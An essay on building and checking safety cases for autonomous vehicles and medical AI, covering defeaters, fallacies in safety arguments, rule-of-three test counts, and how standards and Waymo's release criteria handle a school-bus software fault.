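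Engineers usually draw the safety case as a tree. The top claim is that the system is safe for a particular use, the subclaims below it should together imply it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test result. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning between them might be wrong. "The car may not detect the bus's stop arm when a lorry is parked alongside" is a good defeater because an engineer can check it, whereas "The software may have faults" is too vague to be useful.

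People who write a safety case want the system to pass, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing such cases, therefore asks them to search systematically for defeaters, for example by writing a "countercase" that argues for the opposite conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, the team must either refute a defeater or accept it and change the argument or the system. Until it does, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. For example, an open doubt about what a car does after it detects a school bus leaves the top claim unsupported, even if the branch about sensors is strong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team dismissed a defeater and what it assumed, so that reviewers can reconsider the decision if circumstances change.

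### Naming the faults in the inference

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three real safety cases, two for European air traffic and one for a Swiss radioactive waste repository. The reviewers found 45 fallacies, only two of them in the repository's case. In one air traffic case, the claim that the design of pilots' training was valid rested on four premises, but three of them were only that parts of the training had a specification.

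The researchers then compiled a list of 33 fallacies common in safety arguments. Several of them fit the inference from perception to safety:

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of key evidence | The argument lacks evidence that its conclusion needs | "It detects more, so it is safer", with nothing about what it does next |
| Fallacious composition | The argument infers that the whole is sound from its parts, ignoring how they interact | A new prediction method and an old courtesy rule that together sent cars past school buses |
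| Arguing from ignorance | The argument treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it | "No collisions occurred", after a small number of encounters |
| Unrepresentative sample | The tests differ from the conditions of use | A mammography threshold set on images from older machines |
| Equivocation | One word has two meanings | "Errors" on a medical exam and "errors" that kill patients |

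The main fault is the missing evidence for premise 3, which a company could supply. Composition is harder to fix, because a company could test its prediction software and its decision rules separately, get excellent results for both, and still have cars that pass school buses.

According to Greenwell and colleagues, an argument that cites a lack of counter-evidence does not commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance if someone has searched for that evidence thoroughly enough. We can partly calculate how thorough the search must be.

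Reviewers can easily miss fallacies. In the air traffic case with the most fallacies, the two reviewers together found 29 but agreed on only four, partly because one of them stopped marking a recurring mistake. At least two people should therefore review a safety argument separately before comparing their findings.

### A procedure for checking the argument

The following steps work for any of the systems discussed so far:

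1. **Name the decision.** "Drives safely" is too broad to test. "Stays stopped for a loading school bus", "calls this woman back" and "tells this patient to go to hospital now" are decisions that a system can get right or wrong.
2. **Match each piece of evidence to a stage.** A lidar unit's range is about acquiring information, and a MedQA score is mostly about analysing it. A crash rate covers all the stages but doesn't separate them.
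3. **Ask for evidence of correct action given correct detection.** This means looking only at cases where the system had detected the hazard, and counting how often it then did the wrong thing.
4. **List the goals that could conflict with the right decision.** Then test situations in which they do.
5. **Check that the test conditions match those of use.** For a chatbot, this means testing it with people who describe their own symptoms.
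6. **Decide in advance what would reopen the argument.** Each warning sign needs a number, someone who watches it and a planned response.

This procedure still uses evidence about perception. *The missing link* (2021) presents a template for a safety case about a car's perception alone, with limits on how often the software may misperceive its surroundings. The main safety argument refers to this case as a module, so nobody has to treat it as the argument for the whole car.

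### A robotaxi and a stopped school bus

Here is a sensor-based safety argument for a made-up robotaxi:

- **Claim:** The car is safe around stopped school buses.
- **Reasoning:** A car that sees the bus and every child near it can avoid hitting them.
- **Evidence:** The sensors cover all directions and have not malfunctioned. The software recognised the bus in all of 100,000 test images. No car has hit a child near a bus.

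All of this evidence could be true of a car that drives past every school bus it sees. The reasoning is similar to Waymo's remark about its sensors in the school bus recall report.

The repaired version begins with a narrower claim: "With the current software, in Austin, the car moves off while a stopped school bus is still showing its stop signals, or fails to stop for it, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters." The claim needs these subclaims:

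| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater to refute |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and reads its signals in time to stop | Miss rates at different distances, angles and light levels | A parked lorry hides the stop arm |
| After reading the signals correctly, the car stays stopped until the bus withdraws them | Encounters with correct detection, many of them with another goal that favours moving | The software ranks some other goal higher, such as making way for the bus |
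| If it can't tell whether the signals are active, the car waits | Encounters with unclear signals, and a record of remote assistants' mistakes | An assistant wrongly says that the signals are off |
| Waiting doesn't create a worse danger | Waiting times, rear-end crashes, delayed ambulances | The car treats every parked school bus as if it were loading |
| The tests resemble the streets where the car drives | A comparison of bus models, road layouts and local traffic laws | Tests cover only daylight, but children board before sunrise |
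| The results apply to the current software | Repeated tests after each update | A change elsewhere gives the decision rule different inputs |

The second row is premise 3 for this one decision. Naming the decision also makes the search for conflicts manageable, because only 19 of the 190 pairs in a ranking of 20 considerations involve waiting for a school bus. Testers can stage each of those on a closed course, for instance by having another bus approach from behind while the stopped one has its lights flashing. They should also combine several conflicts, since a ranking that works for each pair may still fail when three goals compete.

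The subclaim about waiting is needed because a car that never moved again after seeing a school bus would satisfy the top claim. Someone therefore has to decide how much unnecessary waiting is acceptable, much as the people running a screening programme have to decide how many healthy women to call back.

### How many encounters are enough?

Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the answer here too. If p is the probability of failure at each of n independent encounters, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

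n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n independent encounters without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 encounters, and with two, about 6,300.

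Even good software can fail this test. A car with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. The company should therefore plan for more encounters than the minimum and fix the number before it starts. If it kept testing until the figures looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

By the same rule, the sensor-based argument's 100,000 images show that the software misses fewer than about 3 buses in 100,000. But they put no limit on how often the car drives off after recognising one. In the formula for harm per encounter, the company therefore has a tight bound on m but none on h2.

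Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 3,000 encounters took place at 60 bus stops, 50 at each, and that the car always behaves the same way at a given stop. The company then has only 60 independent results, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 5%. Running one simulated scene 3,000 times is even worse. Testers can reduce the problem by varying the street, the bus, the weather and the other traffic, but they can vary only the factors they think of.

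The limit of 1 in 1,000 is a choice. A fleet that met 200 loading school buses a week could illegally pass one every five weeks and still comply. Parents may think that is far too often. The rule of three gives the amount of evidence a limit requires, but not whether the limit is acceptable. A stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 encounters.

### Why a software update can void the evidence

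The 3,000 encounters are evidence about the software that was driving at the time. An update may change p. Even a 1% chance that an update makes the car pass one school bus in five adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected failure rate, twice the limit in the claim.

Collecting new encounters on the road may also take longer than the software stays in production. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025. If they met a loading school bus once every 10,000 miles, which is a guess, they would need 15 weeks to collect 3,000 encounters. The software with the school bus fault was in production for 11 weeks.

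A company doesn't have to start from scratch with each new software version. It can replay recorded encounters through the new software, stage difficult ones on a track and run many variations in simulation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo's release reviews combine tests of the new software with road data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". The safety argument needs to justify that claim of relevance. In the school bus case, engineers who analyzed only the updated prediction component would have found nothing wrong with the decision rule. They would have had to trace which decisions use those predictions and then test every one.

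For faults that get through, UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to find out why. The claim can also be false when the measurement has not crossed the threshold. The standard does not allow a company to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. For school buses, collisions and traffic citations are lagging indicators. A leading indicator might be how often a car starts to creep forward while the stop arm is out.

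Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA describes such monitoring in practice. Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring on September 22, 2025. In October, its engineers investigated why such events were becoming more frequent and traced the fault. On October 30, Waymo decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and the first cars received it on November 5, 44 days after the first event. The fleet drove more than 12 million miles in that time. If a threshold had been set in advance, the first few events after a major release would have reopened the safety argument immediately, and Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses while it looked for the cause.

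### What the existing rules require

**UL 4600** is a voluntary standard that requires a company to write a safety argument for the whole vehicle, so it covers decisions in principle. But its non-profit publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), said it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means. An independent assessor must audit the case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor may work for the company, which doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

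UL 4600 is more specific about perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft that went to a vote required a company to support its claim about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. A car could have very low rates of both and still make the mistake at the school bus. The standard gives a careful company a good structure for an argument about judgment, but a company that took less care could probably comply with a thin argument.

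**ISO 21448**, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO (2022) gives as examples a car's failure to perceive its surroundings correctly and unexpected behaviour caused by its decision-making algorithm. The standard has separate clauses for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm and the integrated system. It also covers scenarios that engineers don't yet know about, monitoring after release and remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions.

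ISO 21448 separates perception from judgment more clearly than the other standard does, because under it a test of the sensors cannot replace a test of the planner. But it lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, and one of its examples is a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. A car could stay within such a limit despite a serious fault in how it handles school buses, because it encounters so few of them. A new edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO.

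**Waymo's release criteria.** Favaro and colleagues describe 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies the same analysis before any safety-relevant software update. Some of the criteria measure what the cars do, including their compliance with traffic rules per encounter and impeded progress. The software ranked roughly these two considerations in the wrong order at school buses. Waymo can also approve a release for certain cities only, cap its mileage or roll it out in phases, and can suspend all or part of the service if monitoring turns up a new danger.

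This comes closer to testing judgment than anything either standard requires. Waymo published the criteria in May 2025, yet the August release with the school bus fault presumably met them. Waymo doesn't publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether it counted encounters with school buses separately or included them in an average over all traffic rules, where a few failures would hardly show. Favaro and colleagues themselves say the criteria are not sufficient on their own.

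**Medical AI.** In the United States, most image-reading software needs no trial with patients, so the manufacturer can often support its application by measuring accuracy on stored images. The FDA can approve certain future changes in advance if the manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which specifies the changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but these reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual decline in accuracy.

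The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to show with clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, and to keep collecting such evidence after it goes on sale. This comes closer to requiring evidence that patients end up better off, though accuracy studies can still make up much of what manufacturers submit. Once the EU AI Act's rules for medical devices apply, manufacturers will also have to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. This is a good start, but it doesn't require manufacturers to show that those people catch the machine's mistakes. Whether the American and European device rules apply depends on the purpose for which a company sells its product, so a general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice usually falls outside them.

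### Whether anyone can measure judgment

One could object that this requires a measurement nobody knows how to make. People agree on how to check whether a car detected a bus, but reasonable people disagree about how fast it should pass a queue outside a school, or whether a patient who had a bad reaction should risk another dose. Waymo says the industry has no consensus even on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

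Many individual decisions have a clear standard, even though the objection is right about judgment in general and a single score for it would probably be useless. For example, the law specifies what to do at a loading school bus. Where there is no law, experts who disagree about the best choice can often agree on which choices are unacceptable. Doctors did much the same for the test of 31 language models when they rated thousands of possible actions by their likely harm. If the experts still disagree, the company can assign a number to how bad it considers each kind of error and let a regulator challenge those numbers. The company has to weigh these errors anyway, because its software acts at some threshold even if nobody has written it down.

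Part of the objection still holds. No list of decisions can include a situation that nobody foresaw, so a fleet could pass every test on the list and then encounter a traffic break for the first time. The best a company can do is keep some unusual test scenarios hidden from its developers, check whether the car slows down or waits when it doesn't understand something, and claim no more than those tests support.

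### Whether demanding proof costs lives

The other objection is that people get hurt while everyone waits for proof. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have. At two million miles a week, taking the whole fleet off the road would lead to roughly six more injury crashes a week if people drove those miles instead. Where eye specialists are scarce, as in parts of Thailand, someone could lose their sight because of a delay.

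These are good reasons not to withdraw a whole system because one decision lacks proof, but they are much weaker reasons to leave that decision unrestricted. In November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, driving in Austin while pupils were being picked up and dropped off, as the school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). If Austin accounted for a tenth of the fleet's miles and those hours for a fifth of Austin's, the restriction would lead to about one additional injury crash every eight weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the violations are, but it is far less harm than the objection implies.

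Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That figure doesn't show that the cars were safe around school buses, and Waymo didn't conclude that they were, since it was recalling the software. Greenwell and colleagues call this kind of inference fallacious division, which means concluding that a part is sound because the whole is.

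A company can also start operating before it has gathered all its evidence. It can begin where a mistake would do little harm, collect encounters there and expand as the limit on the failure rate comes down. For example, it could let its cars drive all day but route them away from school bus stops at loading times until staged tests and replayed encounters had produced the first few thousand results. A hospital can similarly run new software in the background first, as the London clinics did.
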